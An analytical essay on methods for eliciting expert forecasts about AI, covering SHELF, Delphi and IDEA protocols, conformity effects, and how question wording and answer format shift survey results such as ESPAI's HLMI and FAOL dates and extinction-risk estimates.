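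The facilitator asks the group to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts don't all have to hold the same belief. An expert can accept a wide final curve while privately preferring a narrower one. If the group can't agree, later versions of the method use an average, as Hanea and colleagues note.

SHELF depends heavily on its facilitator, who chooses the order of speakers, when to interrupt a confident expert, whether to ask a silent one for an opinion and when to decide that the group has agreed. Suppose five experts favour a median of 20 years and a sixth, who has run the only relevant project, favours 60. The group may settle on a different probability distribution if the facilitator asks the sixth for reasons early on than if the facilitator first proposes 25 as a compromise.

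The evidence pack can influence the group before anyone speaks, because whoever prepares it chooses which studies to include and how to summarise them. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, recommends giving experts the evidence early enough to review it and asking them for ranges before quantiles. An expert who starts with a central guess tends to stay too close to it when choosing the limits.

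SHELF ends with a single answer from the group. Analysts can compare it with the individual curves from the start, but they can't tell from it who changed their mind, or whether an expert who stopped arguing was persuaded or just gave up.

### Anonymous rounds with feedback

In a Delphi study, experts fill in a questionnaire separately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then fill it in again, often several times. A loud or senior expert can't dominate, because the experts don't know who wrote which comment. But the analysts control almost everything the experts learn about each other.

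For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts from September to November 2025. The experts judged 24 risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of privacy, and skipped most questions about risks outside their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also rated who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for dealing with it. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

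Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the ratings, the anonymous comments and a language model's summaries of the comments. One summary, on AI systems pursuing their own goals, begins with "concerned experts" and mostly covers their arguments, mentioning experts who doubt that AI has goals of its own only near the end. The twelve original comments were available below it, but an expert who stopped reading halfway through the summary would have seen only the concerned experts' arguments. Reversing the order for a random half of the panel would have shown whether it affected the ratings.

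The questionnaire also came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers. This saved time, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it. An unchanged rating could mean that the expert had considered the feedback and rejected it, or had clicked through without considering it.

On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional measures. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than \$100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues say that experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They don't report how far the answers moved between rounds, and every expert was offered feedback, so the published results can't show whether feedback brought the panel closer together. Someone else may be able to calculate the movement from the study's public data.

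They counted a vulnerability or responsibility rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. Among ratings of how vulnerable groups such as AI users were, 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5) reached consensus, but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3) did. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because a median of 5 requires at least half of the panel to have answered 5, which is already close to the 60% threshold, while a median of 3 requires much less agreement.

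### Discussion followed by private revision

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts investigate the question and answer it alone, compare answers and discuss their reasons, then answer alone again. They don't have to agree, and analysts average the second answers. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends hiding experts' names so that seniority doesn't affect how others judge their estimates.

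Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of starfish that divers would count or how warm the water would get. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 people stayed for the second round. Monitoring data later supplied answers to 13 of the 14 questions.

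Participants gave a low value, a high value, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the first two. The analysts then converted every range to 80% confidence. If $b$ is the best estimate, $l$ the low value and $m$ the stated confidence in percent, the new lower limit is

$$l_{80} = b - (b - l)\frac{80}{m},$$

and the upper limit follows in the same way. Someone who was 60% sure of a range from 4 to 10, with a best estimate of 6, would see it widened to about 3.3 to 11.3. Participants could reject the change in the second round, but it was the analysts who had put the new numbers in front of them.

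The groups discussed their answers by email for ten days. Hemming collected the comments and sent them round daily. On the starfish question she asked "to hear from people at the lower and higher ends", which drew out the reasons behind unusual answers. One participant, who had predicted 60 starfish per two-minute tow of a diver behind a boat, had confused the count with a percentage of coral cover and corrected the answer to 0.6. The divers later counted 0.14 per tow.

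To compare accuracy across questions, the analysts rescaled each one so that the lowest best estimate anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. A participant's error over $N$ questions was then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\log_{10}\frac{x_n+1}{b_n+1}\right|,$$

where $x_n$ is the rescaled true value and $b_n$ the rescaled estimate. A perfect score is 0. If the truth lay at the bottom of the range, an error of 0.042 would mean an estimate about 10% of the range too high, and an error of 0.027 would mean about 6%.

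| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Median error of individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median error of groups | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Questions on which a typical group's 80% range contained the truth | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Both individuals and groups improved slightly. Averaging the first answers within each group reduced the error more than the later discussion and revision did. People were reluctant to change their minds, and the median participant revised only three of the 13 best estimates. Of the 44 people who revised any, 36 became more accurate overall and eight less accurate.

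Discussion may not account for all of the improvement. Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without feedback, and they point out that asking people to reconsider might have helped by itself. Participants also got news from outside the study. Reports of mass coral bleaching became widespread late in the discussion period, and estimates on the bleaching question typically rose.

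### Shared information or conformity

Experts' answers may move closer together after feedback because the experts learned something from each other, or just because they disliked standing apart. Suppose five experts expect some event in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 years, a mean of 40. If each moves halfway to the mean, their new answers are 25, 30, 35, 40 and 70. Their disagreement has halved, but the mean is still 40 and nobody has learned anything about the event. If instead the fifth expert discovers that she misread the question and changes 100 to 30, the mean falls to 26.

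Conformity can even make the experts look more accurate. If $x_i$ is expert $i$'s answer, $\bar{x}$ the mean of all $n$ answers and $T$ the truth, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 = (\bar{x} - T)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

The average individual error is the group's error plus the disagreement among its members. When everyone moves towards the mean, the disagreement shrinks but the group's error stays the same, so individuals improve on average even though the group's combined answer is no better.

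The reef study shows some signs of conformity. The typical participant's revisions brought their best estimate closer to the truth 67% of the time, but changes in the typical group's average did so only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Conformity can't be the only explanation, because the groups' errors also fell overall and some corrections, like the one about starfish, had an obvious cause. Hemming and colleagues saw little evidence of groupthink, since most people stuck to their first answers.

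Private revision removes the social reward for agreeing, such as pleasing a senior colleague, though seeing everyone else's numbers may still influence experts. Written reasons help analysts see why an estimate changed. "I used the wrong units" and "I hadn't seen last year's count" suggest information, while "I was far from the others" suggests conformity. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and they may make up a respectable reason afterwards.

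A randomised comparison would give better evidence. One third of the experts could answer again without learning anything new, one third could see only the group's numbers, and one third could see the numbers and the reasons. The difference between the first and second thirds would measure the effect of seeing the numbers, and the difference between the second and last thirds would measure the added effect of the reasons.

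Karger and colleagues found that months of debate in the XPT produced little convergence on AI. The eightfold gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters comes from the forecasts they made after the debate. Strong conformity would have closed much of this gap, and so would an exchange of facts if one side had lacked information that the other could supply. Each group probably kept the outlook it had brought to the debate. No measurement exists that could correct a forecast of extinction the way a starfish count can correct a mistaken estimate about starfish.

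### Comparing protocols and facilitators

The best way to choose a protocol would be to try several on the same questions, but hardly anyone has done this. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared three ways of combining judgments for a clinical trial: a simple average, the classical model and SHELF. SHELF did best, but the study had only three experts, and SHELF's joint answer drew on a discussion that their individual answers could not reflect. Hanea and colleagues call the results very preliminary, and in 2021 they knew of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols properly.

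There is even less evidence on facilitators. Hanea and colleagues knew of no study of how facilitators influence group dynamics in expert elicitation. Their intuition is that experienced facilitators probably handle groups better. The reef study can't test this because Hemming handled the discussion for all eight groups.

An experiment would need several facilitators who each run several groups. For example, analysts could randomly divide 240 experts into 40 groups of six and randomly assign five groups to each of eight facilitators. Every group would receive the same evidence and questions. If $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance that comes from the facilitators, $\sigma_G^2$ the variance between groups with the same facilitator, and $m$ the number of groups each facilitator runs, then

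$$\text{variance of the facilitators' averages} = \sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{m}.$$

If each facilitator ran only one group, analysts could estimate only the sum of the two variances. With five groups per facilitator, they can estimate $\sigma_G^2$ by comparing groups that had the same facilitator, and subtract its contribution.

The same experiment could test particular facilitator behaviours. Half of the facilitators could call on the quietest member first, while the rest let anyone begin. Or the organisers could show some facilitators an invented earlier estimate and see whether their groups' answers moved towards it. Finding out which behaviour gives more accurate answers would require questions that resolve soon, for instance within a year. But analysts could measure straight away how much facilitators change a forecast of HLMI or extinction, because they would only need to compare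 the groups' answers with each other.

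## Defining the event

Analysts also have to say exactly what the experts should forecast. "Human-level AI" could mean software that does office work as well as an average employee, or machines that outperform the best surgeons and cost less. ESPAI uses two definitions that look almost the same, yet in all four waves they have produced forecast dates more than half a century apart.

### All tasks and all occupations

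One group of ESPAI respondents forecasts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecasts full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. The table compares the two questions as Grace and colleagues describe them.

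| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and cheaper than human workers | The same |
| Work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Feasibility |
| Assumption about science | It continues without major negative disruption | None stated |
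| Preceding questions on occupations | None | Four particular occupations, then one that the respondent expects to be among the last automated |

In each wave, the averaged forecast for FAOL reached 50% much later than the one for HLMI.

| Wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

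The forecast years from the 2024 survey come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. The gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed since 2022, but in relative terms it is wider than when the survey began. In 2016, FAOL was forecast to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI (120 years against 45), and by 2024 this had risen to 4.1 times (74 years against 18).

The order of the two forecasts is even stranger than the distance between them. Working as a surgeon is arguably one very complicated task, and the FAOL definition itself calls an occupation "the task". On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL can't come later than HLMI. For every year $t$, the cumulative distributions should satisfy

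$$F_{\text{FAOL}}(t) \geq F_{\text{HLMI}}(t).$$

If each respondent's beliefs followed this rule, the averages would follow it too, apart from sampling error. But the averages break it, even in the near term. In the 2023 forecasts, the probability of HLMI reached 10% in 2027, ten years before the probability of FAOL did. No respondent visibly contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the two questions.

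The review by Sarma and colleagues cites the gap as a framing effect, meaning that people answered differently because analysts presented the same thing differently. Grace and colleagues use that label more cautiously, only to the extent that the two questions describe the same event, and they say they don't know what causes the gap.

### Testing the explanations

Respondents may not think of an occupation as a task. "Task" suggests something short with a clear end, like reading an X-ray. A radiologist also has to notice when a referral makes no sense, argue with colleagues and take the blame for mistakes. Some respondents may also picture tasks as computer work and occupations as including manual work. If these interpretations explain the gap, HLMI forecasts should move later when the question says that a surgeon's entire job counts as one task, and the gap should remain when the two questions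 differ only in asking about tasks or occupations.

Two other results from 2023 favour this explanation. Even the forecasts for two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, were later than the forecast for HLMI, which would be inconsistent for anyone who counted surgery as a task. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 years to human-level performance, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This fits the explanation because an area of AI research, such as computer vision, is more like a collection of tasks than a job.

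The assumption about science could matter too. Only people answering the HLMI question had to assume that no major disruption would interrupt scientific work, so people answering the FAOL question were free to allow for wars or economic collapse. Suppose the two events are the same and $d$ is the probability of a major disruption. Without the assumption, a respondent should answer

$$P(\text{by } t) = (1-d)\,P(\text{by } t \mid \text{no disruption}) + d\,P(\text{by } t \mid \text{disruption}).$$

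The 2023 HLMI forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be roughly 30% in 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 is 10%. Even if a disruption made automation by 2037 impossible, $d$ would have to be about two thirds to reduce 30% to 10%. It is hard to believe that researchers thought such a disruption was that likely within 14 years. Adding the assumption to the FAOL question would probably bring its dates forward, as this explanation implies, but not by 69 years.

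People answering the FAOL question have also just thought about particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last that machines take over. Someone who has said that machines won't replace judges until 2150 can't consistently say that machines will be able to do every job by 2060. People answering the HLMI question aren't prompted to think of the hardest case. If the prompt causes the gap, FAOL forecasts should be much earlier when the FAOL question comes before the questions about particular jobs. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because respondents gave late forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers before they had to name a last occupation.

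"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody has a job. Some respondents may have forecast when that would happen, even though they were instructed to consider only feasibility. If so, a neutral label such as "Milestone B" should produce earlier dates. No published result tests this directly.

### Spelling out an event's parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In one of their experiments, people gave "natural causes" of death a lower probability than the total they gave for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, although both cover the same deaths. Listing specific causes reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

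In the theory, each description $A$ has a support $s(A)$, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that $A$ is true and its alternative $B$ is false is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Listing the parts of $A$ tends to raise $s(A)$, and listing the parts of $B$ tends to raise $s(B)$.

Heart disease or cancer alone is enough to cause a natural death, but full automation requires machines to master every occupation. A list of occupations therefore shows more ways for FAOL not to have happened by a given year, since one occupation that machines can't do is enough to prevent it. Suppose a respondent's support for "by 2060" and "not by 2060" is 3 each, which makes the judged probability of FAOL by 2060 50%. If thinking about surgeons and AI researchers doubles the support for "not by 2060", the probability falls to $3/(3+6)$, or 33%, and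 the respondent needs a later year to get back to 50%.

The theory predicts a gap in the right direction, but it fits ESPAI imperfectly. The FAOL question doesn't list any occupations, though respondents had seen some in earlier questions. The theory is also about judged probabilities, whereas half the respondents gave years. And it doesn't explain why people expected machines to take longer to replace surgeons than to master every task, because a question about surgeons alone doesn't break anything into parts.

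### An experiment to separate the causes

ESPAI's two questions differ in their key word, in the assumption about science and in the questions that precede them, and the survey always changes all three together. A split-sample experiment would vary each one separately. Analysts would write a version for every combination, which makes eight, and randomly give each respondent one of them. Let $w$ be 1 if the question says "occupation" and 0 if it says "task". Let $d$ be 1 if the assumption about science is missing, and let $q$ be 1 if questions about particular jobs come first. If $T$ is the number of years until a respondent's probability reaches 50%, then

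$$\ln T = \beta_0 + \beta_w w + \beta_d d + \beta_q q + \text{interactions} + \text{error}.$$

The interactions allow for combined effects. For example, the preceding questions may matter more when the main question is about occupations. ESPAI has included only the versions in which $w$, $d$ and $q$ are all 0 or all 1, so the gap measures the total of all the effects but not their individual sizes.

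Because the model uses logarithms, each effect multiplies the number of years. For example, saying "occupation" might double it, dropping the assumption might multiply it by 1.2, and asking about particular jobs first might multiply it by 1.6. Together they would multiply it by 3.84, turning the 24 years for HLMI into 92, almost exactly the FAOL figure for 2023. But multipliers of 1.1, 1.2 and 2.9 would give about the same result, and then the preceding questions would be the main cause and the word "occupation" would hardly matter. Finding out which explanation is right would require asking the six missing versions of the question.

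The preceding questions would have to cover the same jobs in every version. Where the main question is about tasks, they would have to describe a surgeon's job, for example, as "everything a surgeon does". Analysts would also have to spread the two answer formats evenly across the versions. The sample is large enough, since 2,488 people answered one question or the other in 2023, which would give about 311 per version. Every respondent would contribute to the estimate of each effect, so each comparison would have about 1,244 people on each side.

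A random half of the respondents who get the task versions could also read a sentence saying that a whole occupation counts as a task. If their forecasts moved most of the way to the FAOL date, the misunderstanding would be about what "task" means. Without such evidence, analysts who combine the two questions into one forecast, as Adamczewski does in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), must assume that both measure the same event.

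### Other definitions of human-level AI

In their 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked about "human-level machine intelligence", which looks easier to reach than HLMI. It exists when machines can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The machines may fall short on nearly a tenth of these tasks and don't have to be cheaper than people, so this event should come before HLMI. But the 289 researchers who forecast it gave it, in aggregate, a 50% chance of happening by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 forecasts for HLMI with the same method, the equivalent year was 2058.

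Respondents may have read both definitions as "AI as good as people" and paid little attention to the details, but another result from the same survey suggests that the details may have mattered. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the original HLMI wording. The 49 whose answers they could match gave a 50% year of 2076, 16 years later than the new respondents gave for the easier event. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but in 2016 the 49 had given 2062, only four years later than the full sample. If they were still only slightly more sceptical than other researchers, most of the 16 years would have to be due to the wording or to chance. With 49 people, chance is a serious possibility, and the change in their own forecast from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant.

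LEAP set a different kind of bar in the spring of 2026, when it asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI would be a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile of their field, judged by 2025 performance. It must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes AGI as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard.)

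Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming that this would happen, they estimated when. The median expert put the probability at 80%, and the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The year 2050 is conditional, so the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance overall is later. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the probability of a majority agreeing by 2050 is $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. A straight line between the published points puts that around 2057 or 2058, so a headline that leaves out the condition makes AGI seem seven or eight years closer.

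| Question | Work covered | Standard | Cost | Reported year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, ESPAI 2023 | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| FAOL, ESPAI 2023 | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| Human-level, Zhang and colleagues 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid person | No condition | 2060 |
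| AGI, LEAP 2026 | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | At most five times human labour | 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 |

The years in the last column are forecasts of different events, so they don't show the range of opinion about any one event. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median year of 2047, the same as ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave for HLMI, but the two figures could match only because the differences between the surveys cancel out. LEAP's question leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost, which makes the event easier. It also requires a product that people can buy and a standard near the top of each profession, which makes the event harder. Nobody knows how many years each of these differences adds or removes. The surveys also asked different people at different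 times, and LEAP reports the median of individual answers, while ESPAI averages whole curves.

The conditions on ESPAI's results are also easy to overlook. The HLMI forecast of 2047 assumes undisrupted science, so it would be too early for anyone who expects disruption. Respondents estimate the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. Someone who gives 5% under that assumption, but sees only an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 4%.

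### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP uses its own panel's opinion to settle the AGI question because no instrument can detect AGI. It used the panel in a similar way in its first wave in 2025, and the published result caused a dispute that November. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human programmer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

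The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, first presented these figures as probabilities, so experts appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

Critics pointed out that panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. One compared this to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70% or 90%, but is almost certainly not 55%.

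A short calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let $p$ be the probability that progress is in fact rapid, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that case and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway. The expected share is

$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

The expected share equals $p$ if the whole panel would recognise rapid progress when it happens ($a = 1$) and nobody would see it when it doesn't ($b = 0$). But experts already disagree about what current systems can do. If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 15%, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of only 12%. If $a$ is 50% and $b$ is 5%, it implies 40%. These calculations also assume that panelists reported the average share they expected. Someone who saw a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress might instead have answered 100%, because that was the single most likely result.

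The critics also objected that the institute had left out the words "best matching", which matter because a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. They added that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress, which leaves no option for people who expect AI to stall. One LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers this case, since those people can predict votes for "slow", and that others had said the slow scenario had already come true. He defended reading the shares as probabilities of the best match, and explained that asking about the panel's later votes lets the organisers reward accurate predictions.

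By early December the institute had corrected *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, because readers cannot recover $p$ from the question. The objection to the slow scenario is harder to settle. A person who expects no progress could still answer sensibly, but the 28% combines such people's answers with those of people who expect exactly what the scenario describes. The scenario may also have made fast progress seem normal to everyone who read it. Giving a random half of the panel a fourth, slower option would show whether it did.

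The 2026 AGI question avoids this flaw because panelists gave the probability of a single event, that *more than half* of the panel will agree AGI has arrived. Their answers are therefore real probabilities, though of a vote rather than of AGI's arrival itself. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050.

### Three questions about extinction

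ESPAI also has three versions of its extinction question, and each respondent gets one. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the time limit. The table gives the results that Grace and colleagues report for 2023.

| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
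|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. People might also use AI they fully control to build a devastating weapon. So the probability for loss of control shouldn't be higher than the probability for AI advances in general, yet its median estimate is twice as high.

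The gap between the medians exaggerates how much the two groups differ. Many respondents give round answers such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer at least 10%. The share who did so differs by only four percentage points between the groups, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. In 2024 the median for the general question also rose to 10%, according to Portfolio, although the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

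Respondents may also see little difference between the two causes. When Kauk asked language models what would most likely cause such an outcome, 88% of their answers were loss of control. If researchers would answer similarly, the two questions are about nearly the same event.

AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk and that this finding is robust across question variants. Answers to the three variants it tried were similar, which shows that changing the cause or adding a time limit makes little difference. But all three use the same long phrase about extinction and disempowerment, ask for a percentage and appear in the same questionnaire, so they can't show what would happen if any of those features changed. The college graduates in Karger and colleagues' study, who read examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", gave far lower estimates.

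Two questions can also have the same median answer but different means. Every respondent in 2023 divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, which AI Impacts counts as further support, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. The mean should if anything have been higher, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or something similar, and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have discouraged very high answers.

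The phrase the three questions share is hard to interpret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over their future and any way to regain it. Humanity isn't extinct if a small group survives, and disempowerment can happen gradually, without any disaster. ESPAI's respondents have to decide for themselves whether such cases are "similarly" severe. One may count a comfortable life under AI systems that nobody can overrule, while another may count only outcomes in which most people die. "Permanent" is also unclear, since a respondent who thinks humanity might recover after a thousand years could answer either way.

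Two researchers who both answer 5% may therefore disagree about what the danger is. One may see a 5% risk of extinction and almost no risk of anything else on the list, while the other may think extinction is practically impossible but fear a slow loss of control over governments and companies. A government would need different policies for these two dangers. The 5% figure also can't be compared directly with the XPT's 3% among AI experts, which is for extinction alone.

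Analysts could find out what respondents mean by giving one random group the existing question and asking another for separate probabilities of extinction and of disempowerment without extinction. Because either outcome is enough for the event to happen, Tversky and Koehler's theory predicts that the two probabilities would add up to more than the answer to the combined question. The split would still show which outcome researchers have in mind, but the total might be higher only because analysts asked about the two outcomes separately.

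## Choosing the form of the answer

After defining the event, analysts have to decide what kind of answer to ask for. ESPAI uses two formats: fixed years, where respondents give a probability for each year listed, and fixed probabilities, where they give a year for each probability listed. People with settled beliefs should produce the same curve in either format. But in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities.

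The published year would have been about 2040 if everyone had received fixed probabilities, and about 2057 if everyone had received fixed years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

### Two routes to the same curve

Mara, the invented respondent, could answer 2045 when given 50%, or 47% when given 2043, and both points would lie on the same curve. In the earlier notation, her year $q_p$ for a probability $p$ and her probability $F(t)$ for a year $t$ obey the rule

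$$q_p \le t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad F(t) \ge p.$$

Analysts can use this rule to test whether the two formats agree, without fitting curves. Because ESPAI assigns the formats at random, both groups should hold the same mix of beliefs. Apart from chance, the share of people who say the probability reaches 50% within 20 years should therefore equal the share who give a probability of 50% or more when asked about 20 years.

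Adamczewski published the answers from 2023 as respondents typed them. The table gives the medians.

| Format | What respondents were given | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% | 50 years | 100 years |
| Fixed years | 10 years | 10% | 0% |
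| Fixed years | 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Fixed years | 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The HLMI answers fail the test. In the fixed-probabilities format, at least half of respondents said the chance would reach 50% within 20 years. In the fixed-years format, the median chance at 20 years was 30%, so fewer than half gave 50% or more. The median answers put a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format, but at ten and 40 years in the fixed-years format. The published figures of 17 and 34 years come from fitted and averaged curves, but the raw medians show the same doubling, so curve-fitting didn't create it.

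Retail sales, one of the four occupations in the FAOL block, shows the gap even more clearly. With fixed probabilities, 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do the job. With fixed years, the median probability for 2043 was 50%, and a quarter of respondents gave 30% or less. So at most 75% gave 2043 an even chance or better, compared with the 85% implied by the other format. With roughly 390 people in each format, a difference that large is unlikely to be random. The median probability for 2073 with fixed years was 90%, but more than 85% of the people given fixed probabilities named an earlier year for 90%.

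The difference had the same direction in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that it also appeared when workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, answered similar questions during preparations for the 2016 survey, so it isn't limited to people who study AI. The same page calls the evidence "modest" and mentions no sign of the bias outside these surveys. The bias may not appear for every milestone. A reader compared ten of the narrower milestones from 2016 at a range of ten years and found later forecasts under fixed years for five, no difference for three and earlier forecasts for two. That is about what chance could produce.

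### Why fixed years might give later forecasts

Respondents may treat the years offered as a hint about which dates are reasonable. Someone who expects HLMI in four years may see a list that starts at ten and conclude that four is an odd answer. This tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen is called anchoring. It could explain the HLMI result, but it fits the FAOL result poorly. Among respondents who could name any year, the median date for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years away. The list ended at 50 years, so anchoring on it should have made FAOL forecasts earlier. Yet the fixed-years respondents gave a median probability of 10% at 50 years, whereas a straight line between the other group's medians gives about 23%.

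A dislike of stating high probabilities could also push the fixed-years curve later. A respondent who is 90% sure may type 75% to be safe, but can't do this in the fixed-probabilities format, where the survey supplies the 90%. Two results count against this being the main cause. More than a quarter of respondents typed 100% for retail sales by 2073, so they weren't avoiding high probabilities. The HLMI forecasts also differ by a factor of two at 10%, where nobody has to type a high number. If people avoided both ends of the scale, they would also raise their lowest probabilities, and fixed years would produce earlier forecasts for the next decade.

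Overconfidence alone does not seem to explain why the two forms of question produce different HLMI answers. If people given fixed probabilities named years too close together because they were too sure of themselves, their 90% year would come too early and their 10% year too late. In the HLMI answers, both years come earlier than the fixed-years answers imply.

The fixed-probabilities format poses a different problem for people who think an event may never happen. They have to name a year in which the chance reaches 90%, even if they think it never will, whereas the fixed-years format lets them enter 0% or 20% for every date. Some apparently typed an enormous number, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years and the median was 70. Others may have left the box empty. AI Impacts reports that respondents most often skipped the question about the number of years until machines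 could do an AI researcher's job, which 10% left blank. If everyone who skipped it would have named a very distant date, the reported median is the 45th percentile of everyone who saw the question. That would make the fixed-probabilities forecast somewhat too early, but skipping is unlikely to have halved it.

Respondents may start from the present, when the probability is zero, and not move far enough from it. This would fit all of these results, though ESPAI doesn't test it. Respondents asked for a year would give one that is too early, while those asked for a probability would give one that is too low, which shifts the whole curve later. The two formats would therefore give different forecasts for both near and distant events.

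Analysts could test this by reversing the order. A random half of the fixed-probabilities group would give the 90% year first and work back to 10%, and a random half of the fixed-years group would start with the most distant year. If people stop too soon, the gap should shrink or change direction. Separately, randomly varying the years offered, such as 5, 10 and 20 or 20, 50 and 100, would measure anchoring on the list. Neither change would make the survey longer.

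### Which format to believe

AI Impacts says that it doesn't know which format gives more reliable answers. Nobody can check which one comes closer to what respondents really think, because their beliefs can be observed only through their answers to questions. Few researchers already have a probability of HLMI by 2043 in mind. They work one out when they answer a survey, and the format affects how they do it. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates undefined or unstable, and might object to describing the spread of answers as disagreement.

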